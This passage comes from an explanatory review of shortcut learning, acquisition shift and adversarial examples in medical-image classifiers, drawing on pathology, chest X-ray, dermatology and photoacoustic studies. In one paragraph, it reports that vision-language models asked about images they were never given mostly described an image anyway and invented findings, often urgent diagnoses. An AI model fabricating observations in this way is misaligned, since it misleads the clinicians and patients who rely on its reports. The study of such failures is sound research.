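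A positive margin means that the tissue's label matters more than the centre in deciding which patches are similar. Grisi and colleagues computed it for 20 pathology models on 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue from the Camelyon collection. They also measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the label and the centre. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, centre | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or less |
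|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L identified tumour equally well, but with Hibou-L, a typical patch was about 2.6 times as far from matching patches at other centres as from mismatched patches at its own. Seven of the 20 pathology models had a negative median. DINOv2-B, a control trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median than 11 of the pathology models, although it was the worst of all the models at identifying tumour.

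The models did better on two other collections. One model had a negative median on the first and none did on the second, though every model had some patches in both collections on which the centre dominated. Grisi and colleagues also tested four models that summarise a whole slide instead of a patch. Only one of the four had a positive median on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres.

To test whether such embeddings lead to shortcuts, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them while gradually strengthening the link between centre and label in the training data. Zech and colleagues had similarly varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. Classifiers built on models with higher margins lost less performance as the link grew stronger. The rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 on the three collections. It was lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, on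 images from centres outside the training data, where differences other than the planted shortcut also affect the result.

### Changing only the scanner

Medical centres differ in their patients, surgeons, stains and equipment. *SCORPION* (2025) introduced a dataset that isolates the effect of the scanner. It contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, so if a model gives different answers for the same sample, the scanner caused the difference.

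*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that also scanned the same slides on different scanners. The AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration changed with the scanner. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when its score implies 90% confidence. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray network had a similar problem with its thresholds at Stanford.

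*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of white blood cell images, goes a step further by removing the cue from the embeddings. The study deleted the three directions in which embeddings from different scanners differed most, then retrained a simple classifier and tested it across scanners. Macro-F1, which averages over cell types and penalises both missed cells and false alarms, rose by 0.063 on average across scanners and did not fall on images like the training data. The original classifiers had therefore probably relied partly on scanner-related information.

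The gain was 0.145 and 0.126 for two general-purpose DINOv2 models but at most 0.05 for DinoBloom, a model designed for blood cells. DinoBloom still did badly on one outside dataset, so that failure must have another cause. How easily the scanner could be identified also did not explain which model was most robust. In Grisi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models that recorded the centre most clearly almost always had the lowest margins. How clearly a model records the source may therefore be a useful warning for some kinds of image but not others.

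### When the shortcut is part of the tumour's biology

Some pathology models predict biomarkers, molecular properties of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. In a March 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined such models using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

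Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* gives the example of a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can score well on BRAF by recognising the instability, but will then fail on tumours that have one without the other. When Dawood and colleagues tested models within a single group of tumours, such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with the instability, accuracy fell substantially. Pathologists already assess tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks. For some biomarkers, grade alone gave about 75% accuracy, while the models' overall accuracy was just over 80%.

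We should expect accuracy to fall somewhat within a stratum even for a fairly good model. When all the tumours are high-grade, the model can't use grade to predict the mutation, though it may still detect something specific to the mutation. The result shows that much of the models' overall accuracy came from the correlates, but it doesn't rule out that they had also learned something else.

These correlates are harder to detect than differences in stain or scanner. BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability probably occur together at the next hospital too, so an external test could miss the shortcut, as it could with chest drains and pneumothorax. Testing within strata works better here because the correlate is constant within each stratum, so the model can't use it to tell cases apart.

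### Skin photographs

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, tested much more ordinary changes. They trained networks to distinguish melanoma from moles, and on three sets of images the networks performed comparably to dermatologists or better. Young and colleagues then rotated and flipped the test images and altered their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset.

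For some lesions, the network's answer changed without any artificial change to the image. Staff at a San Francisco veterans' hospital had photographed 79 lesions more than once, and for 24 of them the answer depended on which photograph the network received. Most changes in score were small, with a median of 0.014 under the artificial transformations. Many of the reversals, though they still matter to the patients affected, therefore probably involved lesions whose scores were already near the threshold.

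Distribution shift may not explain these errors, because training had already included rotated images and changes of brightness and contrast, and the experiment did not identify any particular shortcut. The errors resemble adversarial examples in that the correct diagnosis stays the same while the network's answer changes. Young and colleagues also counted a lesion if any of several transformations changed a network's answer, which is a very crude version of an attacker's search for the worst perturbation. But a rotation usually changes many pixels by far more than eight brightness levels, so we cannot infer from these results how the networks would respond to a small computed perturbation.

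The networks' confidence showed clearer evidence of shift. On images from the hospital's remote dermatology service, one network was right 77.2% of the time, although its scores implied 90.7%. It had not been trained on two kinds of keratosis, a rough or warty growth, and was about as confident that these were melanoma as it was about real melanomas. The AUC was higher on hand-picked images than on everyday clinical ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Surgical ink around a lesion can also mislead such networks, and since anyone could add it on purpose, it belongs with the deliberate attacks.

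### Cues for beer, beans and hardware

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports that they used more than 25,000 images, and that the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans. The accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided beer or beans, but the networks did better than chance.

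Networks could identify the clinical site from a knee X-ray with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine. If diet differs between sites or groups of patients, a network can predict it indirectly, even though nobody thinks the knee itself shows what a person drinks. Hill said that when the team stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A network that predicts something better than chance on new images from the same collection may therefore have found no bodily sign of it.

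Even machines of the same model can differ enough for a network to tell them apart. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, in which tissue absorbs short laser pulses and gives off ultrasound. A computer uses the ultrasound to build an image of, for example, the blood's oxygen content. Four machines of the same model differed in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Bender and colleagues corrected the images of 295 people from two of the machines to reduce such differences, but a network could still tell the two machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres across, at several wavelengths, it reached 0.98.

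Detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, was much harder than identifying the machine, and networks did it with an AUC of about 0.77. Bender and colleagues varied the correlation φ between machine and disease in the training data from −1 to 1. If ill and healthy people are equally numerous and each machine images half of them, a φ of 0.5 means that one machine imaged three quarters of the ill people and a quarter of the healthy ones. Sorting patients by machine then gives an AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75, by the same formula used for sorting them by hospital. At that correlation, identifying the machine works about as well as looking for the disease.

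A network trained at φ = −0.5 did well only when the test images had the same correlation or a stronger one, and its AUC declined steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. Some bias appeared even at a correlation strength of 0.25. With no correlation in the training data, the network did about equally well on every test set, even though its early layers still encoded which machine took the image. This agrees with Zech and colleagues' result on their balanced dataset. However, the two machines were slightly different versions of the same model, so the experiment may overstate how much two machines of the same version differ.

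### Does scale help?

A larger archive of training images should include more scanners and laboratories, and some evidence suggests that it makes models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 models. But those models also differ in design and training method, so the correlation does not show what more data would do for any one of them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which neither a model's size nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicted its robustness.

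Some newer models do transfer better. UNI2-h scored slightly higher than UNI on de Jong and colleagues' index (0.93 against 0.88), and Virchow2 clearly higher than Virchow (1.2 against 0.93). *HERO* (2026) reports that its own model had the highest robustness index of those it compared on PathoROB. That model was trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms, far fewer than its closest rivals used. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result suggests that the choice of slides and training method can matter more than the number of slides.

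A model's rank can also depend on the test. In Grisi and colleagues' study, Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two collections. Its developers trained it only on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which also supplied one of those two, so familiarity may explain some of its success there. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because other models trained on the same archive gained no such advantage.

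Results are mixed for vision-language models, which learn from images together with text such as captions or radiology reports. The text might direct them towards disease and away from the scanner, since reports seldom describe the colour of a stain. CONCH, which learned from captions, tied for the highest median margin on Camelyon, but MUSK, another model trained on images and text, had only 0.04. In the blood-cell experiment, deleting three scanner directions improved a classifier built on CLIP, a general vision-language model, by 0.129 and made almost no difference to one built on BiomedCLIP, its biomedical counterpart. This may mean that the BiomedCLIP classifier relies less on the scanner, but a classifier can also do badly on a new scanner for reasons that deleting three directions does not remove.

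### Answering without the image

Vision-language models can also answer questions about images they were never given, which a classifier that receives only pixels cannot do. Mohammad Asadi of Stanford University and colleagues asked 12 models questions about images, such as which tissue a slide showed, but sometimes left the image out. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, the models occasionally pointed out that there was no image, but most of the time they described one anyway and answered the question. This happened in all 20 fields that the team tested and was especially pronounced in medicine, where the invented findings tended towards diagnoses that need urgent follow-up.

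The models also did well on standard benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues' March 2026 preprint shows that a model can get many answers right by using the wording of the questions as a shortcut, combined with what it has learned elsewhere. The preprint does not establish that the models ignore images when they receive them.

A model that answered from the question alone would give the same answers whichever scanner made the image, so it would look perfectly robust to acquisition shift. Before treating a stable score as evidence of robustness, an evaluator therefore needs to run the same questions without the images and see how far the score drops.

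## Why does training favour a shortcut over signs of disease?

Training rewards any cue that lowers the average error, and the hospital an image came from can be a very strong one. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. The odds of pneumonia are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, and they differ between the hospitals by a factor of

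(0.342 / 0.658) ÷ (0.012 / 0.988) ≈ 43

By comparison, a sign that appears in 75% of patients with a disease and 25% of those without it raises the odds only threefold.

### A model with two cues

A small example shows what the best possible classifier does with a cue like this. Suppose half the images show the disease, and the classifier receives two cues, each with the value +1 (pointing to disease) or −1 (pointing to health). A disease sign s is right in 75% of the training images, and a site mark m in 90%. Once the label is known, neither cue gives any further information about the other. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum:

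log-odds = s · ln(0.75/0.25) + m · ln(0.90/0.10) = 1.10 s + 2.20 m

The classifier predicts disease when the sum is positive. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.10, the sum is positive exactly when m is positive, so the prediction always follows the mark. The disease sign affects only the confidence of the prediction, which is right 96% of the time when the cues agree and 75% when they conflict. No other rule based on these two cues would be more accurate on the training data, and more images from the same source would not change the weights.

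| Where the classifier is used | Mark agrees with label | Accuracy, both cues | Accuracy, disease sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Hospital where the mark is uninformative | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Hospital where the mark is reversed | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| An attacker sets the mark | 0% | 0% | 75% |

In this model, an attack on the mark is the most extreme distribution shift, and reliance on the mark causes both kinds of failure. The 75% in the last row is for an attacker who can change only the mark. An attacker who could also change the disease sign would reduce both classifiers to 0%. The model does not show whether a small perturbation could change either cue.

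The problem would be less visible in the AUC. Where the mark is uninformative, the two-cue classifier is right only half the time, but its AUC is 0.625 because it still ranks images with the same mark by the disease sign. Several disease signs together could also outweigh the mark, since three independent signs of this strength would have a combined weight of 3.30.

Real networks can follow a similar pattern. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell younger from older adults using slices of brain MRI scans. For each age group, they drew 90% of the training images from one sex and one of two large population studies. Accuracy was 96.3% on new images with the same correlations, 70.2% on images without them and 27.2% when the correlations were reversed. The 70.2% means the network had also learned some real signs of age.

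Müller and Berens got a similar result for fluid around the lungs when the patient's sex matched the label in 95% of the training X-rays. The AUC was 0.79 on test images without the correlation and 0.46 when the correlation was reversed. In both studies, the networks also had to predict the correlated attribute (here, the patient's sex), which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation. Countermeasures against the shortcut already helped when sex matched the label in 70% to 85% of the X-rays. In a handwritten-digit task, where stroke thickness was correlated with the label, the countermeasures made little difference until the match exceeded 85%. Networks may therefore start to rely on some cues at weaker correlations than they need for others. The two-cue model can't explain this, because it includes only how often each cue is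 right.

### Why a network may ignore a better cue

The best classifier in the two-cue model gives the disease sign some weight, but a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, may give it almost none, even if the sign is the more reliable cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency to learn only the simplest useful feature. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature alone allows. For example, a classifier needs only one threshold if every diseased image is bright and every healthy one dark, but two if healthy images have medium brightness and diseased ones are either very bright or very dark.

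In one proven result, a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with two features that each determine the label, one using a single threshold and the other using two, along with many coordinates of pure noise. After a few training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but the weights on the two-threshold feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. Part of the reason seems to be that this feature has the same average in both classes, so at first training doesn't push its weights in a consistent direction.

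To find which features a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled feature values among the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. Networks trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones fell to an AUC of 0.5 when the simple feature was shuffled, but kept an AUC of 1.0 when all the complex features were shuffled. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones well, so they had enough capacity and data to do so.

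The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard network designs, including the DenseNet-121 that Zech and colleagues used, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Training can favour a simple feature even when a complex one would give higher accuracy. When the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, fully connected networks still used only the simple one and got about 95% of new examples right. Simplicity bias can therefore lower the internal score too, whereas the mark in the two-cue model raises it.

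#### How one cue crowds out another

The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. Under this loss, each example pushes the network's score towards the correct label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.5 when the network is at chance, but only 0.01 once a site mark alone has brought p to 0.99. The example then contributes very little to learning anything else, including the disease sign.

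*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. One of its experiments brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, trained a network on them and tested it on unaltered pictures. Learning to use brightness had kept the network from learning the other features well.

The effect depends on how completely the faster cue solves the task. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained on points in a plane. When a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the points' horizontal position. A slight shift of the points meant that no straight line could separate the classes, and the network then used the vertical position as well.

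Shah and colleagues' 95% feature seems to contradict this, because the networks ignored the better features even though this one left some examples unsolved. A likely explanation is that the networks memorised the remaining training examples one by one, since they got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones.

It is unclear how far simplicity bias explains failures in hospitals. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. Zech and colleagues' networks and the brain MRI network seem to have used both shortcuts and real signs of disease, so the bias is probably less extreme in ordinary medical images.

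Shah and colleagues also connect simplicity bias with vulnerability to small perturbations. An attacker can fool a classifier that uses one feature by changing that feature alone, whereas if the classifier used all d features of their synthetic data, the attacker would have to change many of them, and the L2 perturbation needed would grow in proportion to √d. They computed a single perturbation that fooled a DenseNet-121 across the digit-and-photograph images, and 99.3% of the perturbation was in the digit. Adversarial training on their synthetic data made networks somewhat more robust, but the networks still ignored the complex features.

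This supports part of the causal reading, since the way the network learned made it easy to attack. But the digit is no more spurious than the photograph, because both predict the label in the training and test images. The network was vulnerable because it relied on too few features, which can happen even when all of them are legitimate.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the two-cue model, the training data favour one rule, so well-trained classifiers should all fail in the same way at a new hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and contrasts it with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on new images from the training source. The classifier a team gets then depends on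 something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons are a simple case, because rules based on position, shape or size all fitted the training pictures.

The two explanations predict different results when a team repeats the training with new seeds. The classifiers should do about equally badly on shifted images if the failure is structural, but if the procedure is underspecified, they should match on internal tests and differ on shifted images. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

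They repeated the experiment with two medical systems, training ten copies of each that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. One system detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still statistically significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

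The evidence from the other system, which classified skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. Of the four skin types tested, only type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale gave a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

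Neither medical experiment identified the cues that the copies used, so the copies that did worse may not have taken a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on a particular shortcut in an experiment with language models. They trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences were, and checked how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did about equally well at the task.

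Avoiding a shortcut affects internal accuracy differently in the two kinds of failure. In the two-cue model, giving up the mark lowers internal accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the procedure is underspecified, a classifier that does better elsewhere may be just as accurate internally, but internal testing can't identify it.

### Training sets skewed by age or sex

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately created correlations and measured how far networks relied on them. They used X-rays from 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, together with the public Boston and Stanford collections. Networks recognised a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.96 in all three datasets. For age, the AUC was 0.72 in the hospital data and at least 0.90 in the public collections.

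Jabbour and colleagues then selected training sets in which one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, so that, for example, sex alone separated patients with the disease from those without it. For comparison, they built training sets of similar size without the correlation, and they tested both sets of networks on patient groups that also lacked it. A skew by sex lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.78 to 0.53 in the Boston data and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the Stanford data. A skew by age also lowered the AUC significantly in both. In the hospital data, where the diagnosis was heart failure, the effect of age was not statistically significant, but the test set had only 111 patients. A skew towards patients with pacemakers did not visibly lower the AUC.

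In these training sets, a network that predicted only sex would have made no errors, so nothing in the data favoured learning signs of disease instead. The networks could have learned either and mostly learned the attribute. One network trained to detect heart failure on the sex-skewed data had an AUC of 0.59 for heart failure, but its scores separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.92. Perfect correlations like these are rare in practice, although early COVID-19 datasets had them.

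Selecting patients to create a correlation changes other things about the data too, so Jabbour and colleagues also kept the images the same and blurred them slightly, using one filter for heart failure and another for the rest. They tried three pairs of filters, each perfectly correlated with the diagnosis, but performance suffered significantly only with the two pairs that a network could tell apart fairly easily. This fits the idea that networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to learn. The difference in blur may be both spurious and non-robust, since swapping the filters would change most pixels very little, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this with an adversarial attack.

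Their remedy was to learn the image features from a different task:

1. Pretrain a network on the Boston and Stanford collections, then train it to detect pneumonia in hospital patients among whom pneumonia does not go with the attribute.
2. Freeze all its layers except the last.
3. Train the last layer to detect heart failure on the skewed data.

The last layer can only reweight features the network has already learned, and features useful for pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs, may also help detect heart failure. On the age-skewed data, the AUC for heart failure was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs with every layer retrained. Without the pneumonia step, pretraining on the public collections and retraining only the last layer gave 0.78.

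The remedy did not remove the shortcut completely. On the sex-skewed data, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.59 to 0.73, but the scores still separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.84. The method also needs a related disease with less skewed data. When Jabbour and colleagues made the blur strongly correlated with pneumonia too, most of the benefit disappeared for the filters that were easier to tell apart.

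### Hospital, disease and image

A causal diagram can help to show which correlations a change of hospital will break. Müller and Berens draw a confounder, a common cause that links the label to another property of the image. If the hospital is the common cause, the diagram has three arrows:

- hospital → disease label, because hospitals admit different patients and label findings differently;
- hospital → image, because their equipment and procedures differ;
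- disease → image, because disease changes how the lungs look.

The image and the label are therefore associated in two ways, directly through the disease and indirectly through the hospital. Ordinary training uses both associations without separating them. At a new hospital, the arrows from hospital to image and from hospital to label may have different effects, while the disease usually changes the lungs in much the same way. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, they removed the arrow from hospital to label. An attacker who adds a mark by hand instead breaks the link between the hospital and the mark, because the mark then appears regardless of which hospital made the image.

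A chest drain has a different place in the diagram, with arrows running from disease to drain to image. The drain would therefore still be associated with disease even if every hospital had the same rate of disease.

### When context is legitimate evidence

Relying on a shortcut may not always be a fault, since doctors use context too. Older patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so a doctor who ignored age would make worse diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues accept that a network may do better by learning a correlation that holds across populations. In the two-cue model, a classifier that ignored the mark would be less accurate at a hospital that never changed its procedures.

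Whether a cue is legitimate depends partly on how people will use the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's history, so the most accurate classifier on the training data would have to use it. But if the classifier is supposed to help a doctor reach that judgement, it will be used on photographs taken before the doctor has drawn any ink.

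A doctor using the classifier can also count the local rate of disease twice. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows that pneumonia is common among the patients there. If the classifier's score includes the 43-fold difference between the hospitals and the doctor then allows for it again, the doctor will be far too confident that a patient has pneumonia. A developer could avoid this by training on data in which every hospital has the same rate of disease, then adding the local rate as a separate number that staff could update.

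Even legitimate context can be open to attack. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that their networks estimated age partly from bone density. A pneumonia classifier that did the same would be using a correlation that holds in most hospitals, but an attacker might still change its answer by altering the bones in the image.

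## Does error on shifted images imply that adversarial examples exist?

In the two-cue model, an attacker could set a cue at will, but the model did not specify how large a change to the pixels this would take. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, estimate the size of that change from errors that are much easier to measure. They add random noise to an image, count how often the classifier gets the noisy versions wrong, and use that error rate to calculate how far the nearest misclassified image should be from the original. The calculated distance is very small. Noisy images are a simple case of distribution shift, so if the calculation holds, a classifier that sometimes fails under this shift should also have adversarial examples.

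### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues call the set of all images that a classifier gets wrong its error set, E. They consider only altered versions of real images and assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Two quantities then describe the surroundings of a clean image x₀:

- The noise error μ is the probability that x₀ falls in E after someone adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
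- The distance to the nearest error, d, is the L2 length of the smallest change that moves x₀ into E.

The two are easy to relate for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between its two answers is flat, so E is the half-space on the far side.

1. A change parallel to the boundary never alters the answer, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters.
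2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. That part is therefore a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.
3. The noisy image is wrong when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
4. Solving for d gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong at σ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. The formula for this distance does not include the number of pixels, n. But noise moves each pixel value by about σ, so a typical noisy image is about σ√n from the original.

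| Image | Pixel values | Typical noisy image | Nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixel values | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| Colour photograph, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| Grey X-ray, 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 22.4 | 0.23 | 96 |

The X-ray row is calculated from the linear model, not measured on an X-ray classifier. If that model gave every pixel equal weight, an attacker could cover the distance of 0.23 to the boundary by changing about a quarter of the pixels by one brightness level each. The noise typically changes every pixel by about 25 levels, yet it causes an error only once in a hundred tries because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

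*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the √n gap for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended it to boundaries that curve gently enough.

### Are the boundaries of real networks flat?

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula predicts real distances. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy versions, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error's distance from the image would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some networks were trained normally, some were trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially.

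Most images fell close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts. These distances are upper bounds, since PGD may miss the nearest error. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so the comparison provides little information about images whose nearest error is farther away.

The prediction is less accurate for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy pandas "indri".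 Unless it did, this boundary must bend away within the range of the noise.

For one CIFAR-10 image, PGD found an error at 0.159 where the formula gives about 0.115. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which does not follow from the error rate beside it.)

Fawzi and colleagues had tested flatness in another way. They let an attacker search for the smallest successful perturbation, but only within m randomly chosen directions out of n. If the boundary is flat, this restriction should make the perturbation √(n/m) times longer. Across four networks, with m as low as n/100, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence that boundaries near clean images are fairly flat, at least for networks of that period. It also means an attacker doesn't need full control of the image. Someone limited to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only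 ten times as long as the smallest one. In the X-ray example, that longer perturbation has length 2.3, which is still about a tenth of the typical noise.

Ford and colleagues found a clear exception in an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did worse in random noise, classifying 78.2% of images correctly at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Networks of this kind seem to apply a threshold to each pixel, which erases small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels but not large ones. The decision boundary is then far from flat, so a high error rate in noise no longer implies a very close adversarial example.

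### A bound that does not need a flat boundary

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the error set E. Under the ordinary isoperimetric inequality, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy image lands in E, and perimeter with the probability that it lands just outside E. Of all sets with a given probability, a half-space has the least probability just outside it.

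For noisy versions of x₀ with an error rate μ below one half, it follows that

median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula. With an error rate μ of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. In a fuller version of the theorem, the share of noisy images within any distance ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). In this example, at least 99% of noisy images lie within 0.47 of an error.

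In the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distance from noisy images to the nearest error was close to the limit set by the networks' error rates in noise. Increasing that distance much would require fewer errors in noise, which is difficult to achieve. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

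The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image x₀ to the nearest error. For images with 3,072 pixel values, a classifier could classify every image within 5.71 of x₀ correctly and every image farther away incorrectly. At σ = 0.1, roughly 1% of the noisy images would be misclassified. A typical noisy image would lie about 0.16 from an error, which is consistent with the theorem, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. Nobody expects a trained network to have an error set like this, but only measurements can rule it out. The claim about clean images therefore depends on the evidence that real decision boundaries are nearly flat.

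Other researchers have tried to derive adversarial examples from errors on clean test images instead. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) does so for artificial data consisting of points on spheres, where reducing ordinary test error is the only way to make adversarial examples rarer. The paper warns that real data may be more complicated, noting that adversarial training had improved robustness without reducing test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits on robustness that apply even to a classifier with no ordinary test errors. In such cases, the geometry of the problem is enough to produce adversarial examples, even without errors on clean images.

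### Few errors in noise do not show that a classifier is safe

The half-space formula also explains why a tester can easily miss adversarial examples. If the nearest error stays at a distance of 0.23 and the noise falls to σ = 0.03, a typical noisy colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is still seven times as far from the clean image as the nearest error is. But the error rate is now about 5 in 10¹⁵, so no one would see an error by sampling.

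Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, demonstrated this on several image collections. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks to tell two classes apart, attacked each test image, and recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation they found. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image they had managed to attack. The figures are medians over pairs of classes:

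| Test on CIFAR-10 | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Computed attack | 90% of all test images |
| Random, up to 2 times as long | 0.17% of the attackable images |
| Random, up to 5 times as long | 2.57% |
| Random, up to 10 times as long | 40.57% |

An image counted as misclassified if at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the answer. On ImageNet, where images have about 49 times as many pixel values, ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 94.2% of images under attack, but random perturbations up to ten times as long changed its answer on only 2.5% of these.

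Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary at distance ε, a random perturbation of length up to r changes the answer with probability at most

½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

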